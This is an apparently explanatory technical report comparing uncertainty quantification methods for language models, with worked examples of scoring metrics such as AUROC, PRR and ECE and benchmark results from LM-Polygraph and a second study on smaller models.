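# Empirical comparisons of uncertainty quantification methods for language models

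## What is being compared, and how a comparison is scored

Uncertainty quantification methods for language models estimate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. A language model is a program that continues a text, and it can answer a question fluently whether or not the answer is true. Nobody can check every answer by hand. But if a method gives each answer a number that tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, software can withhold the answers with the highest numbers, or send them to a person, and let the rest through.

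Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to quantify a language model's uncertainty, and for years each group tested its own methods in its own way. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, gathered 29 methods and variants into one software package so that anyone could run them under common conditions. In a typical comparison, a model answers a set of questions, and a person, a formula or a second model marks the answers. Each method then gives every answer a score, and a summary statistic measures how closely the scores track the marks. By convention, when an answer is more likely to be wrong, its *uncertainty score* is higher and its *confidence score* is lower.

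### Scores from a single answer

A language model builds its answer in small steps. As Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, describe the process, the software cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), the network turns these into lists of numbers and passes them through its layers, and the last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, for instance the most probable, appends it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of n tokens therefore comes with n probabilities, and their product is the probability of the whole answer:

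P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the question and every token before it. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) used the same factorisation for machine translation and speech recognition, because in practice a model cannot directly assign a probability to each of infinitely many possible sentences.

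The product of the answer's token probabilities is the *sequence likelihood*, which much of the literature calls maximum sequence probability, or MSP. The uncertainty score is 1 − P(answer) or −ln P(answer), which both rank answers in the same order. The label is slightly inaccurate because, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out, picking the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable sequence.

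Take a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The product is 0.36, so the uncertainty is 0.64. Now take a six-token answer that runs through the same three probabilities twice. Its product is 0.13 and its uncertainty 0.87, though no single step was shakier than before. The *perplexity score* removes this penalty on length by averaging over tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

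Both answers now come out at 1.41. Malinin and Gales normalise by length because distributions over long sequences can have higher entropy than distributions over short ones. But in a long answer, averaging also reduces the effect of a single very improbable token, such as a wrong date, on the score.

Sequence likelihood and perplexity use only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, while *mean token entropy* uses the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary at each step. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads. The entropy at one step is H = −Σ q ln q, where q runs over those probabilities, and the score is the average of H over the steps of the answer. If the chosen token has probability 0.5, H is 0.69 when one other token has the remaining probability and 2.65 when fifty tokens share it equally, but the sequence likelihood is the same in both cases.

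Much of that spread may be harmless. A model that splits its probability between "film" and "movie" is undecided about a word and not about a fact. *Claim-conditioned probability* (CCP) discounts such choices. For each token of a claim, the method takes the most probable alternatives, swaps each one in, and runs a natural language inference (NLI) model over the result. An NLI model is a classifier, much smaller than the language model, that labels one text as entailing another, contradicting it, or neither. In the formula that Vashurin and colleagues give, the value of a token is

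CCP = (probability of the alternatives that entail the original) ÷ (probability of the alternatives that entail or contradict it)

The original token counts as entailing itself, and neutral words are left out of the fraction. If the original token "film" has probability 0.5, "movie" 0.3, "novel" 0.1 and a neutral word 0.1, then "film" gets 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, instead of its raw 0.5. The uncertainty of the claim is one minus the product of these values over its tokens. The score depends on the NLI model correctly classifying "movie" as a synonym and "novel" as a contradiction.

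All four of these scores are *white-box* methods because they need the model's probabilities. Other white-box methods need the values inside its network. *Black-box* methods use only the text, so they still work when a company offers its model through a service that returns nothing else, as is often the case.

### Scores from several answers

*Sampling-based methods* draw several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree. The software picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, instead of always taking the most probable one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero every sample is the same, and Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) warn in *Generating with Confidence* that their sampling-based scores then become degenerate.

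The most direct score of this type averages −ln P(answer) over K sampled answers, usually after dividing each value by the answer's length. It estimates the entropy of the model's whole distribution over answers, which no one can compute exactly because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. Its weakness is that differences in wording can raise the score even when the answers mean the same thing. CCP addresses the same problem at the level of single tokens.

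*Semantic entropy* groups the samples by meaning first. An NLI model compares them in pairs, and two answers share a group if each entails the other. The score is the entropy over groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula in this form. A black-box version replaces P(c) with the share of samples in the group. Lin and colleagues illustrate the grouping with the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god. Their three sampled answers are "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece", and "Corinth". The entropy computed from shares is ln 3 (about 1.10) if each answer is its own group, and 0.64 if the first two share a group.

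Sameness of meaning is often a matter of degree, however. A fourth sample reading just "Greece" would be neither the same as "Olympia" nor entirely different from it. The *degree matrix* score, or DegMat, which Lin and colleagues introduced, therefore skips the grouping. It takes a similarity sᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 for every pair of samples and computes

DegMat = 1 − (sum of all sᵢⱼ) / K²

which is the average distance between samples. Suppose the two Olympia answers have similarity 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to "Corinth", and every answer has similarity 1 to itself. The nine entries add up to 5.2, and the score is 1 − 5.2/9, or 0.42. The similarity can come from word overlap (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two answers together), which is cheap but blind to word order and unreliable with negation. It can also be the probability of entailment from an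 NLI model. In Lin and colleagues' own tests this choice mattered more than the choice among the several formulas they built on top of it.

The same matrix also gives each sample its own score, which is its average similarity to all the samples, itself included. "Olympia" gets (1 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3, or 0.67, and "Corinth" gets 0.40. This is a confidence score in the strict sense that Lin and colleagues propose. They use *uncertainty* for the spread of possible answers to a question, U(x), which is one number per question, and *confidence* for a score on a particular answer, C(x, s). Semantic entropy is an uncertainty score in this sense. If a test grades all twenty sampled answers to a question, semantic entropy gives them all the same value, so it cannot be used to distinguish the correct answers from the incorrect ones. Most comparisons use either type to predict whether a given answer is right,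 and this report uses "uncertainty score" for both.

Comparing samples cannot reveal an error that appears in all of them, however many are drawn. A model may repeat a falsehood from its training text in twenty samples out of twenty.

### Scores from the model's own assessment

A check that takes less compute is to ask the model to judge its own answer. In *P(True)*, the model first generates an answer, then receives a new prompt that contains the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The confidence score is the probability that the first token of the reply is "True", and the uncertainty score is 1 − P(True). Without access to token probabilities, one can send the second prompt many times and count how often the model replies "True".

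*Stated confidence* doesn't use probabilities, because the model writes its confidence into its reply. Vashurin and colleagues implemented several prompts for this. One asks for an answer and a number together, another asks for several guesses with a number for each, and another asks for the number in a separate turn after the answer. Another asks for a phrase from a fixed list of hedging expressions, which the software converts to a number using survey data on how people read such phrases. Whether the resulting number behaves like a probability is an open question for each model. Shorinwa and colleagues show a chatbot that gives an incorrect record low temperature for Antarctica and, when asked, says it is "100% confident".

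### Scores that need fitting

The remaining methods need data before they can score anything. *Density-based scores* measure how unfamiliar an input or answer looks. As a network processes text it produces long lists of numbers, its hidden states, and one such list can serve as a summary, or embedding, of the text. The method collects embeddings for a set of training examples and computes their mean μ and their covariance matrix C, which records how the numbers vary together. For a new text with embedding h, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance

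(h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the centre of the training examples, giving more weight to deviations in directions where those examples vary little. A variant subtracts the input's distance from the centre of a large general-purpose collection of text. These scores take little compute at the time of use and are good at flagging inputs unlike the training examples. However, an unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, and a model can make many mistakes on familiar inputs.

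*Trained estimators* aim at wrongness directly. Someone collects a model's answers to many questions, marks each as right or wrong, and fits a predictor of the mark. In the simplest case the predictor is a logistic regression on the hidden state h,

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where fitting means choosing the weights w and the constant b that best match the marks. Liu and colleagues describe variants that also take in the token probabilities, and others that retrain part or all of the language model itself. This family is the only one here that learns from mistakes, which gives it an obvious advantage on questions resembling those used for fitting.

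### What each method requires

The table below uses Vashurin and colleagues' classification for access and training data, and adds an entry for trained estimators. K is the number of sampled answers. Lin and colleagues used 20 in most tests and found that 3 already helped a good deal.

| Method | Access to the model | Calls to the model | Data for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood, perplexity | Probabilities of the answer's own tokens | The answer itself | None |
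| Mean token entropy | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each step | The answer itself | None |
| CCP | Probabilities of the top alternatives | The answer itself, plus an NLI model | None |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities; text only in the version that counts samples | K answers, plus an NLI model | None |
| DegMat | Text only | K answers, plus an NLI model or a word count | None |
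| P(True) | Probability of one token; text only if repeated | The answer and one more call, or many more in the text-only version | None |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One, or two if the request comes separately | None |
| Density-based scores | Hidden states | The answer itself | Training examples, without marks |
| Trained estimators | Usually hidden states or token probabilities | The answer itself | Answers marked right or wrong |

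The differences in compute between methods are large enough to matter in a comparison. A sampling-based method with K = 20 uses about twenty times as much compute to generate text, so it is in effect worse than sequence likelihood if the two score equally well.

### Ranking ability: AUROC and PRR

As an example of how the scoring works, six answers have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The answers at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 are right, and those at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 are wrong. The order is nearly perfect, except that one wrong answer (0.3) has a lower score than a right one (0.4).

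*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, with ties counting half. Three wrong and three right answers make nine pairs. The wrong answers at 0.6 and 0.9 have higher scores than all three right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.3 has a higher score than two of them, so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random uncertainty scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

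AUROC requires each answer to be either right or wrong. The quality of a translation or summary is a matter of degree, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. Vashurin and colleagues object that this choice has been arbitrary and makes studies hard to compare. Scoring short answers may also involve a cut-off. Lin and colleagues, for example, had a language model rate each answer between 0 and 1 and counted anything above 0.7 as correct.

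The *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR) avoids the cut-off by imitating the intended use. Discard the most uncertain answer, record the average quality of the rest, discard the next, and so on. The resulting rejection curve for the six answers, after 0 to 5 rejections, runs 0.50, 0.60, 0.75, 0.67, 1.00, 1.00. The dip comes from throwing away the right answer at 0.4 while the wrong one at 0.3 is still in. An ideal score would discard all three wrong answers first, giving 0.50, 0.60, 0.75, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00. Discarding at random leaves the expected quality at 0.50 throughout. PRR is the gain over random as a share of the ideal gain:

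PRR = (area for the score − area for random) ÷ (area for the ideal − area for random)

If we approximate the area by the average of the six points, the PRR is (0.753 − 0.500) ÷ (0.808 − 0.500), or about 0.82. A PRR of 1 is perfect and 0 is random. The PRR is negative when the score does worse than discarding at random, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) notes in a study of classifiers.

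Some studies compute PRR only up to 50% rejection. *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on handing difficult decisions from a small language model to a larger one, does this, arguing that excessive rejection inflates the quality of the few answers left. Vashurin and colleagues also label their result tables "PRR 50%". The cutoff affects the score: over 0 to 3 rejections, the same six answers give a PRR of (0.629 − 0.500) ÷ (0.7125 − 0.500), or 0.61, because the shorter curve ends right at the mistake. A PRR of 0.6 from one study and 0.8 from another may therefore describe the same performance.

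Dividing by the ideal gain helps when comparing models that differ in accuracy. Lin and colleagues report the area under the accuracy-rejection curve without this division. On TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, DegMat reached 85.3 for LLaMA, an open model from Meta, and 93.1 for its successor, LLaMA 2. LLaMA 2 also answered more questions correctly, so random rejection alone gave 61.2 for LLaMA and 76.2 for LLaMA 2. The ideal values were 87.0 and 96.5. DegMat therefore achieved 0.93 of the possible gain on LLaMA and 0.83 on LLaMA 2, which means it ranked uncertainty less well on LLaMA 2 despite the higher raw area.

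### Calibration: ECE and the Brier score

AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores, but a user who reads "90% confident" also wants about nine in ten such answers to be right. This property is called *calibration*. Liu and colleagues define it as perfect when, for every value c, a fraction c of the answers with confidence c are right.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the departure from that ideal. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin:

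ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

Reading one minus the uncertainty as a probability of being right gives the six answers confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. With two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin holds four answers with mean confidence 0.75, and three of the four are right, so the gap is zero. The lower bin holds two wrong answers with mean confidence 0.25, so the gap is 0.25. ECE is (4/6) × 0 + (2/6) × 0.25, or 0.083.

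The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the score does not require bins. For the six answers it is 0.145.

Squaring every uncertainty score gives 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.81. The order is the same as before, so every pair of answers compares the same way and every rejection happens at the same point. However, the confidences have all increased.

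| Measure | Original scores | Squared scores |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| PRR, 0 to 5 rejections | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ECE, two bins | 0.083 | 0.255 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0.317 | 0.308 |
| Brier score | 0.145 | 0.217 |
| Average uncertainty | 0.42 | 0.25 |

With two bins, squaring triples the calibration error. With ten bins of equal width, the error is already large before squaring and falls slightly afterward, because most bins contain a single answer and so have an accuracy of either 0% or 100%. Six answers are far too few for ECE, and real studies use hundreds or thousands. More data reduces the effect of binning but does not eliminate it, so two ECE values are comparable only if they use the same binning.

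A low ECE can also come from a useless score. If all six answers are given a confidence of 0.5, ECE is exactly zero because half of them are right, but AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones, so it worsens from 0.145 with the original scores to 0.25. For the same reason, a difference in Brier score alone is not enough to tell which of the two problems caused it.

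Many uncertainty scores are not probabilities. Perplexity starts at 1 and has no upper limit, and a Mahalanobis distance can be any positive number. To compute a meaningful ECE for these scores, researchers must first convert them to probabilities, using marked answers to find out how often answers with a given score are right. Vashurin and colleagues compared several conversions. One fits a curve that always falls as uncertainty rises (isotonic regression), so it keeps the answers in the same order. Another groups answers into bins by uncertainty and uses each bin's average quality as the confidence, which can reorder answers and change their PRR. They judged the conversions by the mean squared error between confidence and quality, which is the Brier score when answers are marked 0 or 1. Any such conversion needs labelled data, even for methods that the table of requirements lists as needing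 none.

Lin and colleagues argue that ranking has to come first, since overconfidence only matters once there is an informative score to calibrate. That is fair when deciding which answers to withhold. It is less helpful for a patient or a lawyer who sees a single answer with a percentage next to it and has no other answers to rank it against.

### How uncertain a model is, and how good its score is

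The last row of the table, average uncertainty, measures how uncertain the model is overall, while the rows above it measure how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones. These are easy to confuse when comparing models, but either can change without the other. Squaring the scores cut the average from 0.42 to 0.25 without changing AUROC. Assigning the same six scores in reverse order, so that the first answer gets 0.9 and the last gets 0.1, keeps the average at 0.42 but lowers AUROC to 1/9 and PRR to −0.82.

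If one model's answers have half the mean token entropy of another's, the first model may be right more often, it may be overconfident, or it may only have a more uniform style, with fewer ways of phrasing the same thing. To catch wrong answers, a user needs them to have higher entropy than right ones, and none of these explanations establishes whether they do. Comparing the average score with the actual error rate can reveal overconfidence if the scores are on a probability scale. The original scores for the six answers average 0.42 and the error rate is 0.50, so these scores are slightly too low overall, and the squared ones are much too low. Perplexity and entropy have to be converted to a probability scale before this check is possible, and an average of 1.4 on one scale can't be compared with an average of 0.4 on another.

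## Many methods run on a few open models

One way to compare uncertainty scores is to run every available method on a few models, as the LM-Polygraph benchmark does. It grew out of a toolkit that Fadeeva and colleagues released in 2023, and Vashurin and colleagues published the full comparison in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2025. The benchmark's 29 methods come from all the families described above except trained estimators.

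### Tasks and models in LM-Polygraph

Seven of the benchmark's eleven tasks attach one score to a whole answer.

| Dataset | Task | Average reference answer, in tokens | Quality measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation about a text | 4 | AlignScore |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions with no supporting text | 4 | AlignScore |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions | 3 | Accuracy |
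| GSM8K | School maths word problems | 129 | Accuracy |
| XSum | Summarisation | 30 | ROUGE-L, AlignScore |
| WMT'14 | French to English translation | 33 | COMET, AlignScore |
| WMT'19 | German to English translation | 34 | COMET, AlignScore |

In the other four tasks, models write biographies in English, Chinese, Arabic or Russian, and each factual claim gets its own score.

AlignScore is a model that rates how well one text supports another. For questions, Vashurin and colleagues use it to test whether the language model's output supports the reference answer, so a correct answer with an added explanation still scores well. COMET is a model that rates translations, and ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference text.

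The white-box tests use two open models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B. Both are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so the prompt shows the expected format by example, with five solved questions for TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8K and the earlier turns of the conversation for CoQA. Because base models often keep writing after they have answered, the software also cuts off each answer at a length that 99% of the reference answers stay within.

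### Question answering

The table shows PRR up to 50% rejection. The first number in each cell is for Stable LM and the second for Mistral. HUQ combines a token-probability score with a density-based score.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.35 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.48 |
| Perplexity | 0.24 / 0.29 | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.31 | 0.41 / 0.43 |
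| Mean token entropy | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.56 / 0.64 | 0.08 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.36 | 0.34 / 0.43 |
| CCP | 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.48 | 0.35 / 0.43 |
| DegMat | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.34 | 0.40 / 0.44 |
| SAR | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.48 |
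| HUQ | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.47 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.03 / −0.04 | −0.14 / −0.14 | −0.02 / −0.04 | 0.29 / 0.38 | 0.02 / 0.04 |
| P(True) | −0.01 / −0.06 | 0.13 / −0.12 | −0.29 / 0.07 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.03 / −0.03 |

Sequence likelihood and CCP have the highest mean on both models, though SAR ties with them on Mistral. Sequence likelihood achieves this without extra samples or a second model. DegMat has the best or joint best PRR on CoQA and TriviaQA, but its lead over sequence likelihood there is only 0.02 to 0.09.

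On MMLU, sequence likelihood outperforms DegMat for both models. The answer is a single letter, so drawing samples and counting the letters only roughly estimates probabilities that white-box methods take directly from the model's output. Vashurin and colleagues likewise attribute the weak results of sampling-based methods to the short answers and few options, which leave little diversity to measure.

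GSM8K has the longest answers of the seven datasets, and sequence likelihood is ahead of DegMat there too. The version of DegMat that uses word overlap instead of an NLI model does better there, scoring 0.36 on Stable LM and 0.42 on Mistral. The NLI model may be bad at judging whether two worked calculations agree.

SAR, short for "shifting attention to relevance", combines token probabilities with sampling. It first gives each token a weight, equal to one minus the similarity between the full text and the text with that token deleted. Deleting "the" changes little, so "the" gets a small weight, while a name gets a large one. After scaling the weights to add up to one, the method takes the weighted average of −ln pᵢ over the tokens of each sample and turns it back into a probability, P′ = exp(−average). It then raises the probability of samples that resemble other samples:

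SAR = −(1/K) Σₖ ln( P′ₖ + (1/t) Σⱼ gₖⱼ P′ⱼ )

Here gₖⱼ is the similarity between samples k and j, the inner sum leaves out j = k, and t is a constant that sets how much the other samples count. SAR acts like semantic entropy without the hard grouping. In the table, it matches or beats semantic entropy in every cell.

P(True) is close to useless in these tests. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that the models are too small to recognise what they don't know, and cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which P(True) outperformed sequence likelihood on models of 70 billion parameters or more. Another possible reason is that base models aren't trained to answer questions about their own answers.

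Most density-based scores also fail outside GSM8K. They have little chance of doing well in this test because they are fitted on 1,000 examples from each dataset's training split, and the test questions closely resemble those examples. HUQ avoids the problem because it also uses token probabilities.

### Translation and summarisation

For translation, the best method depends on the quality measure. When Stable LM's translations are scored with COMET, sequence likelihood has PRRs of 0.34 and 0.50 on the two language pairs, and DegMat has 0.29 and 0.41. When the same translations are scored with AlignScore, sequence likelihood has 0.09 and 0.11, and DegMat has 0.21 and 0.31. The ranking also reverses for Mistral. AlignScore and DegMat both use a model that predicts whether one text supports another, so some of DegMat's advantage could come from errors the two models share.

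Sequence likelihood fails on summarisation. On Stable LM its PRR is −0.24 with ROUGE-L and −0.09 with AlignScore, and on Mistral both values are 0.06. Semantic entropy and DegMat reach about 0.3 with AlignScore on both models. However, the summaries are too poor for either model to be deployed as a summariser, with an average AlignScore of only 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral. A PRR of 0.3 here measures how well a score picks out a few acceptable summaries from many bad ones.

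Averaged over all translation and summarisation results, PRR is 0.26 on both models for SAR, 0.26 and 0.25 for DegMat, and 0.12 and 0.18 for sequence likelihood. SAR was also near the top in question answering, so it performs the most consistently across tasks.

### How answer length changes the order

Vashurin and colleagues also grouped the outputs of both models on all seven datasets by length in characters, with roughly the same number of outputs in each group. They computed PRR within each group, using AlignScore to measure quality throughout.

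| Characters | Sequence likelihood | Perplexity | CCP | Semantic entropy | SAR | DegMat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
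| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

For answers of one or two characters, such as the letters in MMLU, sequence likelihood has a PRR of 0.71 and DegMat 0.64. DegMat moves ahead at 7 to 24 characters, about the length of a name or a short phrase, and its lead then widens. In the longest group, sequence likelihood is down to 0.26, while DegMat is still at 0.63. Dividing by length does not help, since perplexity falls just as far as sequence likelihood.

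Vashurin and colleagues describe SAR as the most robust method across lengths, but DegMat does better in their results. SAR scores higher than DegMat only in the first group, and it falls up to 0.12 short of a group's best score, compared with at most 0.07 for DegMat.

The length groups also differ in task, so long answers may not be the reason sequence likelihood performs poorly. The shortest outputs are mostly answers to questions, while the middle and longer groups must contain most of the translations and summaries. On GSM8K, which has the longest answers, sequence likelihood beat DegMat on both models.

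DegMat's high values in the longer groups are also hard to reconcile with its results on single tasks. With AlignScore, its PRR was about 0.30 on summaries and between 0.21 and 0.31 on translations, yet it is 0.71 to 0.78 in the groups from 25 to 210 characters. Mixing tasks can produce such a jump. Suppose half of a group is summaries with an average quality of 0.05 and half is translations with an average of 0.84. If every summary has a higher uncertainty score than every translation, rejecting the highest scores first removes all the summaries and raises the average from about 0.45 to 0.84, even if the score orders texts at random within each task. DegMat would have this effect if sampled summaries varied more than sampled translations. The length table also lacks the "50%" label of the task tables, so a different rejection cut-off may explain part of the jump. The table is good evidence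 that token-probability scores suffice for very short answers, but weaker evidence about the effect of length alone.

### Claims within a biography

A single score for a whole biography is of little use when most of its sentences are true and a few are false. For this part of the benchmark, instruction-tuned models wrote biographies of 100 people. An automatic pipeline extracted the claims, and GPT-4 labeled each one as supported, unsupported or unknown. Vashurin and colleagues dropped the unknown ones. Mistral's English biographies contained 2,499 claims, 20.5% of them unsupported. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unsupported claims.

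| Language and model | Sequence likelihood | CCP | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| English, Jais 13B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Arabic, Jais 13B | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Chinese, Yi 6B | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

CCP is first or tied for first in every row. Its lead over sequence likelihood is within the reported margins for Jais in English but well outside them for Jais in Arabic. Biographies can be worded in many ways, and CCP discounts uncertainty about wording.

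This comparison tested CCP against five other white-box scores. It excluded sampling-based methods because a second biography of the same person may not contain the claim being scored. The result therefore doesn't show that CCP is better than methods that measure agreement between samples.

The labels are also less certain outside English. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 98% of the English claims they checked and on 89% in each of the other languages. In Russian, the hand-checked sample contained 15.6% false claims, while the pipeline marked 58.6% of all claims as unsupported. That gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 275 claims, so the Russian row warrants some caution.

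### Scores from text alone

Vashurin and colleagues ran their black-box tests on CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU, using the instruction-tuned versions of Stable LM and Mistral and a closed model, GPT-4o-mini. Sampling-based scores that use an NLI model had the best average results. One of these, EigV, is a continuous measure of how many different meanings the samples contain, computed from the eigenvalues of the same similarity matrix that DegMat uses. Its mean PRR was 0.42 on GPT-4o-mini, 0.38 on Stable LM and 0.36 on Mistral.

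The best stated-confidence prompt for each model scored 0.40, 0.25 and 0.31, so the gap on GPT-4o-mini was only 0.02. The best prompt for GPT-4o-mini asked the model to reason and answer first, then give a number in a second turn. The same prompt scored only 0.13 on Stable LM. On all three models, having the model choose a hedging phrase from a list did worse than the best numerical prompt.

The exception was MMLU, where asking GPT-4o-mini for several guesses and then, in a separate turn, for their probabilities gave a PRR of 0.44, compared with 0.32 for EigV. With four options and a one-letter answer, a model that is fairly sure will give the same letter in nearly every sample, so agreement between samples hides differences in confidence that a stated probability can still show. On Stable LM the two approaches tied at 0.23. The text-only version of P(True) did better than its white-box counterpart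 on TriviaQA, with 0.40 on GPT-4o-mini, but scored about zero on CoQA for all three models.

### Turning scores into confidences

Vashurin and colleagues also tested the conversions described earlier. They fitted each one on the combined training parts of the datasets and measured the squared error between confidence and AlignScore on the combined test parts. For almost every method, isotonic regression and binning were clearly better than stretching the scores to fit between 0 and 1, and also better than replacing them with percentiles. Isotonic regression changed PRR by at most 0.001 for all but one method.

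Binning had much larger effects on the ranking. It raised the PRR of P(True) by 0.78 and lowered that of a simple count of meaning groups by 0.38. P(True) can improve because binning sets confidence from labelled answers. If answers with a high P(True) tend to be worse, binning assigns them a low confidence, which reverses the order. The scores then depend heavily on the labelled data, and the method is closer to a trained estimator than to P(True). Vashurin and colleagues recommend isotonic regression.

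### A second comparison on smaller models

LM-Polygraph's white-box results for question answering come from two models, so a study with other models is a useful check. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran 21 methods on Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3, which they accessed through a paid service and treated as a black box. The datasets were TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval (164 programming problems with automatic tests). In one condition the model gave only an answer, and in the other it wrote out its reasoning first.

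Over the four small models, DegMat and EigV had the best overall rank in the answer-only condition. Sequence likelihood came next and was the best of the methods that need only one answer. The rank averages seven measures, and these overlap. Two of them are the area under the accuracy-rejection curve and the area under the risk-coverage curve, which add up to 100 throughout the results tables and so contain the same information. Three others measure calibration, so they also depend on the conversion to probabilities. AUROC is easier to interpret, and these are its values for TriviaQA with answers only:

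| Model | Sequence likelihood | Perplexity | DegMat | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

P(True) has the highest AUROC of all 16 methods on Qwen3-4B but is no better than guessing on Llama-3.2-3B. It also failed in LM-Polygraph on two models larger than Qwen3-4B, so small model size cannot be the whole reason for that failure.

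### Why the two studies disagree on TriviaQA

On Llama-3.2-3B, DegMat's AUROC is 0.24 higher than sequence likelihood's. EigV matches DegMat, and two other sampling-based methods reach 0.83. In LM-Polygraph, DegMat and sequence likelihood scored almost the same on this dataset, with PRRs of 0.67 and 0.63 on Mistral. AUROC and PRR are different scales, but that alone probably doesn't explain why the gap is so much larger on Llama.

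Differences between the models explain at least part of DegMat's lead on Llama. On Qwen3-4B, sequence likelihood is ahead by 0.09. Ou and colleagues used the same dataset and evaluation framework for both models, so neither the choice of questions nor a correctness rule that favours DegMat regardless of model can account for the Llama result. A rule could still distort the results because of how a model words its answers, for example by marking a right answer as wrong because of the text around it. LM-Polygraph's use of AlignScore protects against that error.

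Another reason to suspect the form of the answers is that ECE and the Brier score are both exactly 51.76% for sequence likelihood on Llama-3.2-3B. The two would match like this if the likelihood were close to zero for every answer, because both would then equal the share of right answers. Near-zero likelihoods suggest long outputs. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a four-token answer has a likelihood of 0.41, while a thirty-token answer has a likelihood of 0.001. The Llama models may have put the answer in a full sentence or continued after it. The solved examples and the length limit in LM-Polygraph discourage both.

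Ou and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA provide a test of this explanation, because they ran the model both with and without a prompt to write out its reasoning. With the prompt, the AUROC of sequence likelihood fell from 0.85 to 0.65, while that of DegMat rose from 0.76 to 0.88. The gap of 0.23 is almost the same as the one on Llama-3.2-3B. A prompt that produces more text was therefore enough to reverse the order of the two methods on the same model and questions.

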